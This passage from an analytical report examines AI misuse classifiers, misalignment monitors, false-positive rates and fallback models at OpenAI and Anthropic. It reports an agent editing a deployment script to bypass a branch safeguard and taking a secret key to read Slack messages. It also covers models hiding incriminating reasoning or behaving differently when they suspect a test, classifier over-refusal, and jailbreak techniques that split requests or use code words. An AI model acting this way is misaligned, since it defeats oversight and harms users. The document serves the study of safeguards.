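| Tasks flagged at level 1 or 2 | 13.62% | 19.46% |
| Tasks where the reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated | 9.6% | 2.8% |

The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but it may overstate the improvement in behaviour. The monitor judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and OpenAI found separately that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, so the monitor may have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour. Astra might also have behaved better because it suspected a test. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. This is somewhat reassuring, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

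The 0.063% is a flag rate, the share of all tasks that were flagged, correctly or not. To calculate a false positive rate, OpenAI would need to know which of the 34 flagged tasks were legitimate, which the monitor's own labels can't establish. The false positive rate at this level could be anywhere from zero, if all 34 flags were correct, to about 0.063%, if all were wrong, and precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

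Even a human reviewer might struggle with some of these cases. In one example OpenAI published, the user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them directly from an unreviewed branch (a separate version of the code that nobody had checked). A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra changed the deployment script to make an exception and tried to deploy. The user had asked to skip the usual review and may have thought this implied permission to get around the safeguard. Or they may not have known about the safeguard and would have wanted Astra to ask. Only the user could say which was true, and the simulation didn't involve the user.

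Another flag is much easier to defend. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

The flag rate also can't be applied to customers' traffic. It depends heavily on the threshold. About one Astra task in 1,600 was flagged at level 3, but about one in seven was flagged at some level. OpenAI hasn't said at which level its customer monitor intervenes. The simulation covered only the final turn of each task, whereas a customer's agent can be flagged at any point in a long run.

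Flag rates vary even within OpenAI. Astra's 0.063% is at least six times the rate of moderate alerts implied by the March figures. The tasks, the severity scale and the monitor may all have changed since then, so the difference doesn't show that Astra behaves six times worse than the models of that period.

### What an API customer gets instead

The review available after a flag differs greatly between OpenAI's internal systems and its API:

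| System | What happens to the work | Who reviews the flag | If the flag was false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal coding monitor, March | The session has already ended | OpenAI's reviewers | Nothing to restore |
| Internal long-running model, July | The monitor pauses it | The employee using the model | The employee lets it continue |
| Highest-priority internal alerts, August | It can continue while staff investigate | Safety, security and research teams | No pause is needed if staff establish this in time |
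| Astra through the API, where stopping is possible | The monitor stops it | The customer | The customer must start a new conversation |

So an OpenAI agent suspected of a critical security violation may continue for half an hour while three teams investigate, but a customer's agent can be stopped before any person has looked at the flag. There are some good reasons for the difference. OpenAI's staff know what their own tests are for, but they usually can't know what a customer meant by an instruction. Reading the customer's conversation would raise privacy problems, and under ZDR there may be nothing stored to read.

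This is a reason to let the customer do the review, as OpenAI does. Like the employee in the July system, the customer knows what the task was for. But the employee can resume the session, and under the 30-minute rule staff can keep the work going if they prove that a flag is false. An API customer has no equivalent way to continue, even with equally good proof.

The lack of a way to respond may also make the monitor harder to improve. When a person in ChatGPT or Codex reviews a pause and continues, OpenAI could treat that as a rough sign that the flag was false. OpenAI tells API developers to compare the agent's actions with the intended work, but its instructions for a stopped request include no step for reporting the result, so OpenAI may never learn that a stop was wrongful.

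## OpenAI's classifiers for biological and cyber misuse

The misalignment monitor checks whether an agent is doing what its user wanted. OpenAI runs separate checks on what the user wants in two areas where it thinks a model could help someone cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. These checks can hold back an answer before the customer receives it. When they wrongly stop work, the cause also tends to be different, because a vaccine researcher and someone building a weapon can ask the same question, and the text may not show which of them is asking.

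### From topic to verdict

According to the Astra system card, OpenAI scans the messages of every conversation in two tiers. The first tier consists of fast classifiers, models that only sort content into categories. They determine whether the content relates to biology or cybersecurity, not whether it is dangerous. Content that any of them flags goes to the second tier.

The second tier is a reasoning model that OpenAI trained for safety decisions. It compares the response with a threat taxonomy, OpenAI's classification of dangerous kinds of help, and blocks the response if it falls into a high-risk part. A student's question about how vaccines work might reach this tier but would presumably pass. Help with troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment might be blocked, because OpenAI lists both this and using agents to find software vulnerabilities on a large scale as examples of the dual-use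 assistance (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes) that the monitor restricts.

OpenAI also trained Astra itself to refuse dangerous requests, but it designed the monitor to block more than the model would refuse. The monitor can therefore block a customer's request that Astra would have answered.

### Activation classifiers

While a language model processes and generates text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. An activation classifier looks for patterns in these numbers that suggest the model may be about to produce harmful content. It can react before the harmful text exists, and it should take little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. The patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes a classifier for each one.

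When the classifier flags content, the system pauses the text being streamed to the user while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the rest of the answer. Otherwise the stream resumes. OpenAI introduced this arrangement with two models of the previous generation, GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The company uses it for "higher risk use cases", which it doesn't define, and sends concerning conversations on to the reasoning model described above.

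If the first check raises a false flag and the second corrects it, the user only has to wait for the pause to end. But a false flag from the misalignment monitor can permanently end an API conversation.

### Cost, delay and false positives

OpenAI could send everything straight to the reasoning model, but this would be slow and expensive. Suppose it handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The first tier passes on 99% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. The second tier then blocks 90% of the harmful conversations it receives and 1% of the legitimate ones. (All of these rates are invented.)

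| | Harmful | Legitimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| All conversations | 100 | 999,900 |
| Sent to the reasoning model | 99 | 49,995 |
| Blocked | 89 | 500 |

The first tier flags nearly 50,000 legitimate conversations, but 99% of them continue after a short delay. If the reasoning model costs 100 times as much per conversation as the first tier, using both tiers costs about 6% as much as running the reasoning model on every conversation.

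The drawback of this saving is that the second tier never checks a harmful conversation that the first tier misses. That is a good reason to set the first tier's threshold low, and is probably why OpenAI lets any one classifier trigger the second tier. But a low threshold also sends more legitimate work to the second tier's reasoning model, which will wrongly block some of it.

In the example, the monitor blocks 0.05% of legitimate conversations overall. But nearly all of a virology lab's conversations would go to the second tier, so about 1% of them would be blocked, 20 times the average. A company that writes advertisements would hardly ever be affected. Similarly, OpenAI says it expects its cyber safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic, but they could still affect a large portion of security professionals' work.

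### Recall on hard cases

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reports the recall of the two-tier system, which is the share of the cases it should catch that it does catch:

| | Checking the prompt | Checking the generated answer | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

"Overall" presumably counts a case as caught if either check catches it. If the two checks missed cases independently, together they would catch about 99% of the biology cases and 95% of the cyber cases. They catch fewer because they tend to miss the same cases, particularly in cybersecurity, where adding the prompt check to the answer check raises recall by less than one percentage point.

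OpenAI gives no false positive rate with these figures. The recall figures aren't production rates, because OpenAI built the test set to be difficult. The company combined borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigations team, and synthetic examples of behaviour it hadn't seen in practice.

Recall on ordinary misuse could be much higher. If nine in ten harmful requests were obvious and the system caught 99% of those and 80.6% of the rest, its recall would be about 97%. Recall could also be lower, because the test set can contain only the kinds of misuse that OpenAI has found or thought of, and real attackers adapt. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards that work for many different requests) in GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing, often within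 hours. OpenAI mitigated the ones it received, but the institute expected to find more. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak for Astra that met OpenAI's criteria.

A false positive rate from a similar test set would be misleading in the opposite direction, because legitimate requests that closely resemble prohibited ones would produce far more false flags than a normal day's traffic, in which most people ask about unrelated topics. To estimate the production rate, OpenAI would need experts to label a random sample of real conversations, with extra sampling from the blocked ones because they are rare.

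OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for previous models, and that this can create friction for benign users. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the safeguards prevent ten times more harm. If the earlier safeguards already caught more than a tenth of the truly harmful activity, better detection of the same activity could explain only part of the increase. The rest would have to come from a stricter policy, more misuse, or more blocks on legitimate work.

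### SecureBio's test

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has measured both kinds of error. It gave the model, with its safeguards on, a set of requests that it thought the model should refuse and a set of benign ones. OpenAI published the results in the Astra card:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refused, of requests meant to be refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed, of benign requests | 99% | 95.3% |

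The share of dangerous requests that got through fell by about half, from 33.8% to 17.1%, while the share of benign requests not allowed rose nearly fivefold, from 1% to 4.7%. Benign requests are far more common, so the smaller percentage-point change can affect more requests. If one biology request in 1,000 were dangerous, then among 100,000 requests Astra's rates would mean refusing about 17 more dangerous ones and about 3,700 more benign ones, or about 220 additional benign requests for each additional dangerous one.

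This could still be worthwhile. OpenAI believes that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help, so an attacker has to get past the safeguards many times. If a project needed five answers, and each request had an independent chance of getting through, the attacker's chance of getting all five would fall from about 0.4% at the older model's rates to 0.015%. An attacker who can rephrase and retry would do much better. By the same arithmetic, an honest researcher who needs five answers would have about a 21% chance of at least one refusal, up from 5%.

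The test does not distinguish a full block from a "soft" refusal, where a jury of models decides that an answer had no real substance. SecureBio noted that the answers that weren't refused varied considerably in risk, so some of the 17.1% may have been harmless. The benign requests in a biosecurity test are also probably closer to harmful requests than most laboratory questions are.

The classifiers may not be responsible for the whole increase in benign refusals. When OpenAI ran a set of benign biology prompts without the monitor, the share that the model itself wrongly refused rose from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% for Astra. The two test sets differ, so one can't subtract one figure from the other, but at least some of the extra refusals probably come from training. A researcher whose request failed would find it useful to know whether the classifier or the model refused it.

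Testers sometimes have to switch the filters off to find out what they protect against. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes capability tests run without OpenAI's biological filters. It found the model highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks, so the filters are restricting real capabilities.

### Security work under standard safeguards

The cost to legitimate users is much greater in cybersecurity. A defender who finds a possible flaw often writes a proof of concept, a small working attack that shows whether anyone could exploit it. This helps to decide which of several hundred flaws to fix first. OpenAI tested how often its models could complete such work under standard safeguards and with Daybreak Blue, a form of access for verified defenders:

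| Task and model | Standard | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---:|---:|
| Proof of concept, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% |
| Proof of concept, Astra | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming, GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% |
| Red-teaming, Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Red-teaming here means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test it. A defender using Astra would complete 24 of 1,000 proof-of-concept tasks with standard access and 920 with Daybreak Blue. Since Astra can do the work, the restrictions must account for nearly all of the difference.

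This doesn't make 97.6% a false positive rate, because OpenAI has decided to restrict this kind of help for unverified users, and a classifier that blocks it is applying the policy correctly. The defender's work is still legitimate, but a classifier that applied the same policy more accurately would also block it. To allow it, OpenAI would have to change the policy or learn something about the user that isn't in the request. Reviewers who checked only whether the classifier had followed the policy would reject this defender's appeal every time.

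Stating a good purpose can't solve the problem, because an attacker can state the same one. If such a statement reliably lifted the restrictions, they would do little to stop attackers. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a personal blog, advises developers to explain in their prompts that security work is defensive and that they own the systems under test. This may help an honest developer whose original request was vague.

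### Who can get trusted access

Daybreak Blue belongs to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which OpenAI checks who applicants are. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Individual members must also turn on stronger account security, because someone who stole a trusted account would get its permissions.

OpenAI ties approval for trusted access to a particular person or service, API project, model and product, so a security company with one approved project can't assume that its other projects have the same access. Daybreak Red, which gives access to specialist models, requires a separate approval. Trusted access also doesn't include zero data retention (ZDR), so a hospital's security team that needs both would have to arrange them separately.

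OpenAI also expects developers to do some of the monitoring themselves. Developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions should check each proposed tool call against the approved scope before it runs, hold ambiguous calls for human review, and block them if no reviewer is available. This seems sensible for work that resembles an attack, though a two-person security firm may struggle to have a reviewer available at night.

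Some legitimate users cannot get access. OpenAI restricts access for entities and jurisdictions that it considers high-risk, which could exclude an honest defender because of where they live. At Astra's launch, the company limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to expand Daybreak Blue later. The biology programme is for vetted organisations, and OpenAI describes no route for individuals like the one for cybersecurity, so an independent biologist may be unable to qualify even with strong proof of identity.

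Those who qualify are still monitored and still can't get the highest-risk kinds of help. In a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI presents this as evidence that the programme doesn't allow everything. But the requests Astra didn't fully complete might include some work that an authorised tester would want to do, and the figure alone doesn't distinguish that work from requests that should be blocked.

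### Losing access during a review

The seven-day suspensions described earlier come from another set of cybersecurity checks in the API, which add up suspicious activity over time. Once the activity exceeds certain thresholds, OpenAI may limit the developer's access while it reviews the activity, before anyone has established misuse. The developer's requests then fail with the error code `cyber_policy`.

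In its documentation, OpenAI describes human review and warnings before it cuts off a single end user, but mentions neither before it cuts off a whole organisation that doesn't send safety identifiers. OpenAI may do the same review in both cases, but its documentation lists fewer safeguards for the measure that affects more people.

Customers with ZDR also face checks on individual requests, probably because OpenAI can't review a history it hasn't stored. The `cyber_policy` error can arrive in the middle of a streamed answer. The documentation describes these checks as an addition for ZDR customers, but the system card describes blocking individual responses in all conversations, so it's unclear what happens when an ordinary API customer sends a single cyber request that looks suspicious.

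OpenAI can also restrict accounts it assesses as higher-risk without suspending them, by making Astra refuse most dual-use cyber requests it would normally allow. It also gives the monitor more context from these accounts. A false flag can therefore make later legitimate work harder, and a security researcher who responds by rewording and retrying may look even more suspicious. OpenAI may prompt affected users to apply for trusted access, but its description of these measures doesn't otherwise mention telling them that the model has become stricter. In more serious cases, OpenAI can suspend or ban the account, which users can appeal through a separate process.

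### Requests rerouted to a weaker model

OpenAI's earlier method could be harder to notice. From February 2026, the company sent suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex requests to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that the newer model did markedly better on coding benchmarks, so the substitution mattered for ordinary programming too.

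In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, a user reported that their coding agent had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging and found a response from 12 February that named GPT-5.2 as the model. A commenter later wrote that the problem had returned even though they had verified their identity. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, another user complained that false cybersecurity triggers were locking people out.

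OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation that this rerouting could affect legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It says on the same page that only the latest test version of the Codex command-line tool showed a notice at first, and that other versions would follow within days. Until then, most users could learn that they had been rerouted only from the model's name in their logs. OpenAI doesn't mention there that a fault misrouted requests in February, and users can't tell from a log entry naming GPT-5.2 whether the flag behind it was wrong.

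Complaints continued after the notices arrived. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* lists reports from April in which the system flagged people who were tidying up a user interface or preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. OpenAI staff thanked one of these users and said the report would help tune the classifier. The reports are users' own accounts. They show what kind of work can trigger a flag, but not how often it does, because nobody has published how many comparable tasks passed unflagged.

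Affected users could report a false positive from within Codex, or regain the stronger model by joining trusted access. OpenAI recognised that joining wouldn't suit everyone and planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. Checking each request is fairer to someone with one odd-looking task, who would otherwise get the weaker model for everything. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI let ChatGPT and Codex users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. They still get a weaker model, but they know this before they rely on its code, and can choose to wait or write that part themselves.

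## Anthropic's classifiers and their refusal rates on live traffic

Anthropic also uses separate classifiers to look for biological and cyber misuse and cut off answers. Its researchers have published how often such classifiers refuse real customers' requests, a figure OpenAI didn't give alongside its recall results. When a classifier stops one of Anthropic's 2026 models, a weaker model can often take over and continue the task.

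### Turning written rules into a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that Anthropic still builds on. The method starts with a constitution, a list of written rules about which content to allow and which to restrict. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and restrict instructions for purifying certain chemicals.

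They then prompt a language model that was never trained to refuse, and it writes both allowed and prohibited questions and answers. They add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. This gives them labelled examples without waiting for real attackers. The allowed examples are essential, because a classifier trained mostly on weapons questions could easily learn to treat all chemistry as suspicious.

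The researchers train two classifiers on this material. One reads the prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. At every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as any one estimate passes a threshold, even in a long answer.

An early prototype of the classifiers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical to use. Anthropic then expanded the list of allowed content and reset the thresholds. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so chance alone could have shifted the result by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. The classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. With them, the model blocked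 95% of a set of unfamiliar jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them.

### What the 2026 version changed

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report two ways around the earlier design. Attackers could split a request across harmless-looking pieces of computer code, or tell the model to answer in substitute terms, such as calling chemicals food flavourings. The answer then looks something like a recipe to a classifier that reads only the answer. The researchers replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its prompt.

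This design was harder to fool but used 50% more compute than the earlier pair, so Anthropic added a first check that needs little compute. In the final system, that check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier built from a small Claude model, and the system combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe. Anthropic trained its probe to detect harmful exchanges from the start, whereas OpenAI's first tier sorts conversations by topic.

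The researchers compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

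The final figure, 0.05% of queries, comes from a shadow deployment that ran for a month from 1 December 2025 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a shadow deployment, a classifier typically labels real requests and records the results without acting on them.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the refusal rate of about 0.05% as a fall from 0.38%, which would be a reduction of 87%. But their own table lists a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation, which makes the reduction only about a third. The smaller figure is probably more accurate, because the 0.38% came from a different model, a different set of rules and a sample of conversations. The final system also refuses more than the two intermediate ones. Its main advantages are that it costs much less to run and resists attacks better.

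A refusal rate also depends on the threshold the researchers set. For most of their tests, they chose thresholds that would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

### What a refusal rate measures

A company can report a refusal rate for a month of live traffic because it only has to count refusals. Like the flag rate in OpenAI's simulation, this rate doesn't separate mistaken refusals from correct ones.

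A refusal rate is a good estimate of the false positive rate only if harmful queries are much rarer than refusals. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million queries produce 500 refusals. If ten of the queries are harmful and the classifier catches nine, the other 491 refusals are mistakes and the false positive rate is 0.049%. But if 500 are harmful and the classifier catches 450, only 50 refusals are mistakes and the rate is 0.005%. The refusal rate works well as a ceiling in both cases. As classifiers improve and refuse less, harmful queries must be even rarer for it to be a good estimate.

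As with OpenAI's monitor, the average rate can be low while the rate for specialists is much higher. Sharma and colleagues reported that the rise was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, when used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers, though their table doesn't show this.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. When Vals AI, which runs benchmarks, tested the model, it had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5's classifiers refused. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting those refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so the classifiers must have refused at least 37% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

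### Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, for general use, and as Mythos, which has looser safeguards, for vetted customers. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that Fable's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests but would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

The 5% counts sessions, so it isn't comparable with the 0.05%, which counts queries. If each session had 20 queries and each flagged session had one refusal, 5% of sessions would mean 0.25% of queries. Heloir Yan writes in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a chat session may be little more than a single request, but an agent's session can last eight hours.

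Much of the over-blocking was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. A more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. As a safety margin, Anthropic still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones.

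The classifiers made Fable 5 nearly unusable for some scientists. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that it switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session in Claude Code, even when he had typed only "hello!" and the agent had read no files. The Executive Brief covered his bug report in *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, but Anthropic admitted only the 5% figure, not the blocking of greetings. Anthropic says the classifiers on its later Opus models review everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations, so a user can trigger them without typing anything suspicious. This could explain what happened to Famulare, but whether it does is unknown.

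In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to allow more harmless uses, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in testing. With Fable 5.1 in September, it promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes a company founder whose users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

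Both figures need some care, because interventions can fall without errors falling. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives for cyber, but says part of the drop comes from now allowing the model to look for software vulnerabilities. That part is a policy change, and the classifier may not have become more accurate. Anthropic also gives no starting rate, so a biologist can't tell whether 85% fewer fallbacks means one a week or one an hour.

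Anthropic has sometimes made the safeguards stricter too. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it, although the company says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the technique had involved only routine defensive work. seconds0 points out in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* that Anthropic can retune a classifier without changing the model, so any measured rate is a snapshot.

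### Exemptions for vetted users

The August correction mostly helped students and people with everyday health questions. Anthropic still advised against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research and told security users to expect high fallback rates. Users in both groups can address this by proving who they are.

Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for security teams and a Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Vetted members can use Mythos, or some of the Opus and Sonnet models with fewer restrictions in their own field, while the other safeguards stay in place. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the cyber programme now includes Opus 5.5, which the company had initially left out.

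Some honest users will be left out, as with OpenAI's trusted access. Only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch. Anthropic describes the life sciences programme as open to verified organisations, so it is unclear whether an independent biologist could join.

Privacy is another obstacle, because Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. Eligible members of the cyber programme who already have zero data retention can keep that arrangement for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are ready. Under that system, the data will stay in the customer's own cloud storage and the customer will do any human review by default, so reviewers will be able to read the flagged work and know what it was for.

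### What the API returns

When a classifier halts an answer, the developer receives a normal response with HTTP status 200, the web's standard code for success, and a `stop_reason` field set to `refusal`. A developer who checks only for errors will therefore miss the refusal. In a batch of requests, a refused item is also marked `succeeded`. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that in Managed Agents, a product in which Anthropic runs the agent, the refused turn ends and the session goes idle.

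The response also names a category, such as `cyber` or `bio`, and usually adds a sentence of explanation. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the category lets a developer tell whether a classifier blocked the request or the model itself declined. Both fields can be empty, but including them is still an improvement on September 2025, when Anthropic supplied no refusal message and told developers to remove or rewrite the offending turn before continuing.

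### How fallback works

In a fallback, Anthropic runs the refused request again on another model. The reasoning behind this is that the danger comes from what the stronger model can add. If Opus 4.8 can't contribute much to a cyberattack, it can answer a question that would be risky for a more capable model. The substitute therefore depends on the subject and on how far the newer model has advanced in it:

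| Type of request | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk cyber work, such as writing exploits | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology, such as virology | No fallback, but safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Some work on developing frontier AI models | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

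In Anthropic's own apps, fallback to a weaker model is on by default. Users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until they switch back. API developers have to turn fallback on, and can either accept Anthropic's choice of substitute or list up to three models themselves. If the substitute also declines or is too busy, the developer still gets a refusal. An agent that starts other agents needs a separate fallback setting for each one's requests.

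Anthropic originally planned a safeguard that would have made Fable 5 less effective for work on developing frontier AI models, without telling the user, by altering prompts or adjusting the model. Thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the first system card, which estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of requests affected could have been much higher within those organisations. If they produced 0.1% of all traffic, 30% of their requests would have been affected, and even if they produced 1%, the share would have been 3%.

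Because the safeguard was hidden, a researcher whose code came out slightly worse could not have known why. After complaints, Anthropic replaced it with a visible fallback within 48 hours. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces the announcement, which also points API developers to an appeal form for requests they think Anthropic flagged by mistake.

### Who pays for a refusal

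According to Anthropic, a refusal before any output is free in the cyber and general categories, but the customer pays for the input in the biology, frontier AI development and reasoning extraction categories. If a classifier interrupts an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text already sent. An answer from the substitute model costs extra, though Anthropic usually gives a credit for loading the conversation into that model.

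Refused requests usually cost little. A refused biology request with 100,000 tokens of input would cost $1 at Fable 5.1's ordinary rate, and much less if most of the input was cached. An agent that keeps retrying could run up a larger bill.

Anthropic says it charges for refusals in the three categories to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it chose those categories because it measures few false positives there. It therefore tracks errors by category, but it doesn't publish the rates. The developer documentation refers to a low volume of false positives, while the help page refers to low rates. If few people send biology requests, the volume could be low even if the classifiers refused a large share of the harmless ones. Anthropic may also not count a refusal that follows its policy as a mistake, as with OpenAI's limits on cyber work, so it could bill a vaccine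 researcher for one.

### Fallback as an alternative to stopping

For a short question, fallback is better than a refusal. In the Vals AI test, fallback raised the GPQA Diamond score from 55.56% to 93.18%, so Opus 4.8 answered most of the refused questions correctly. Fallback also lets an agent finish a job such as a database migration instead of leaving it half done.

The loss is greater when the task needs the stronger model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific work, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its stricter safeguards and fallback on. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, so the safeguards probably caused most of that gap.

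A substitute model that takes over during a long task also starts with less information. It can read the earlier text but usually not the first model's reasoning, which the API drops. If the first model concluded that a file was unreliable but didn't say so in its answer, the substitute may use that file.

Suppose a developer's product uses Fable 5.1 to review 200 papers on antiviral drugs for a hospital in a single conversation. A classifier flags paper 60, and Opus 5 takes over. For about the next hour, Anthropic may send the rest of the conversation straight to Opus 5, including papers that Fable 5.1 would have been allowed to review. The hospital receives one report in one format. If the later reviews find fewer safety problems, this could be because the drugs are safer or because Opus 5 is a weaker reviewer.

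Every response includes the name of the model that wrote it, so the developer can tell which model wrote what. But only the handover carries a special marker, so a developer who logs only the markers would record one substituted answer when there may have been 141. Anthropic doesn't require the developer to tell the end user any of this.

A pause would often be better for work like this, where the results have to be comparable. Anthropic's apps already offer one: if a user turns off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or choose to send it to a weaker model. An API developer can build much the same thing by leaving fallback off, saving the agent's progress and asking the end user how to continue.

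## How often monitors are wrong: two benchmarks and a company audit

OpenAI's flag counts and Anthropic's refusal rates on live traffic don't show how many flags were mistaken, because neither company has published the right answer for each case. Two groups of researchers avoided this problem in 2026 by writing test cases whose answers they already knew. Snowflake, which sells software for storing and analysing data, instead investigated 610 of its real flags one at a time.

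### The harm window

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work. Some contain the split-up requests described earlier. In others, the agent comes across a planted instruction and either obeys or ignores it. The researchers ran 17 monitor configurations on these transcripts, message by message, and put every monitor's suspicion scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

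This test records when a monitor flags a harmful run, while most tests record only whether it does. It uses a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the harmful goal. In the password theft described earlier, the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the deceptive email, and closes at message 68, when it emails the stolen data to the attacker. A flag at message 14, where the agent only drafts the email, is early because an unsent draft does no harm. A flag at message 71 is late. Only the first flag counts, since in a live system it would end the run.

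The researchers then look for the monitor and threshold that

maximise P(t* ∈ W | y = 1), subject to P(t* < ∞ | y = 0) ≤ α.

t* is the message at which the monitor raises its first flag (infinity if it never does), W is the harm window, y is 1 for a harmful run and 0 for a legitimate one, and α is the highest false positive rate allowed, set at 10%. A monitor should place its first flag inside the window in as many harmful runs as possible, while flagging no more than 10% of legitimate runs.

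### Judging actions or conversations

The table shows four of the monitors, all using the same small model, Gemma 4. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful run a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The other columns give the best result each monitor could reach while flagging at most 10% of legitimate runs.

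| What the monitor does | Split-up requests: AUC | Harmful runs flagged | First flag in window | Planted instructions: AUC | Harmful runs flagged | First flag in window |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reads everything, judges the conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | No usable threshold | – |
| Reads everything, judges the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
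| Picks out suspicious quotes, then scores them | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |
| Reads and judges only the agent's latest message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |

The first two monitors read the same text and do about equally well on split-up requests, but only the second handles planted instructions. The AUC of 0.52 is for Gemma alone, but the same monitor did poorly with all nine models that ran it, scoring from 0.50 to 0.71.

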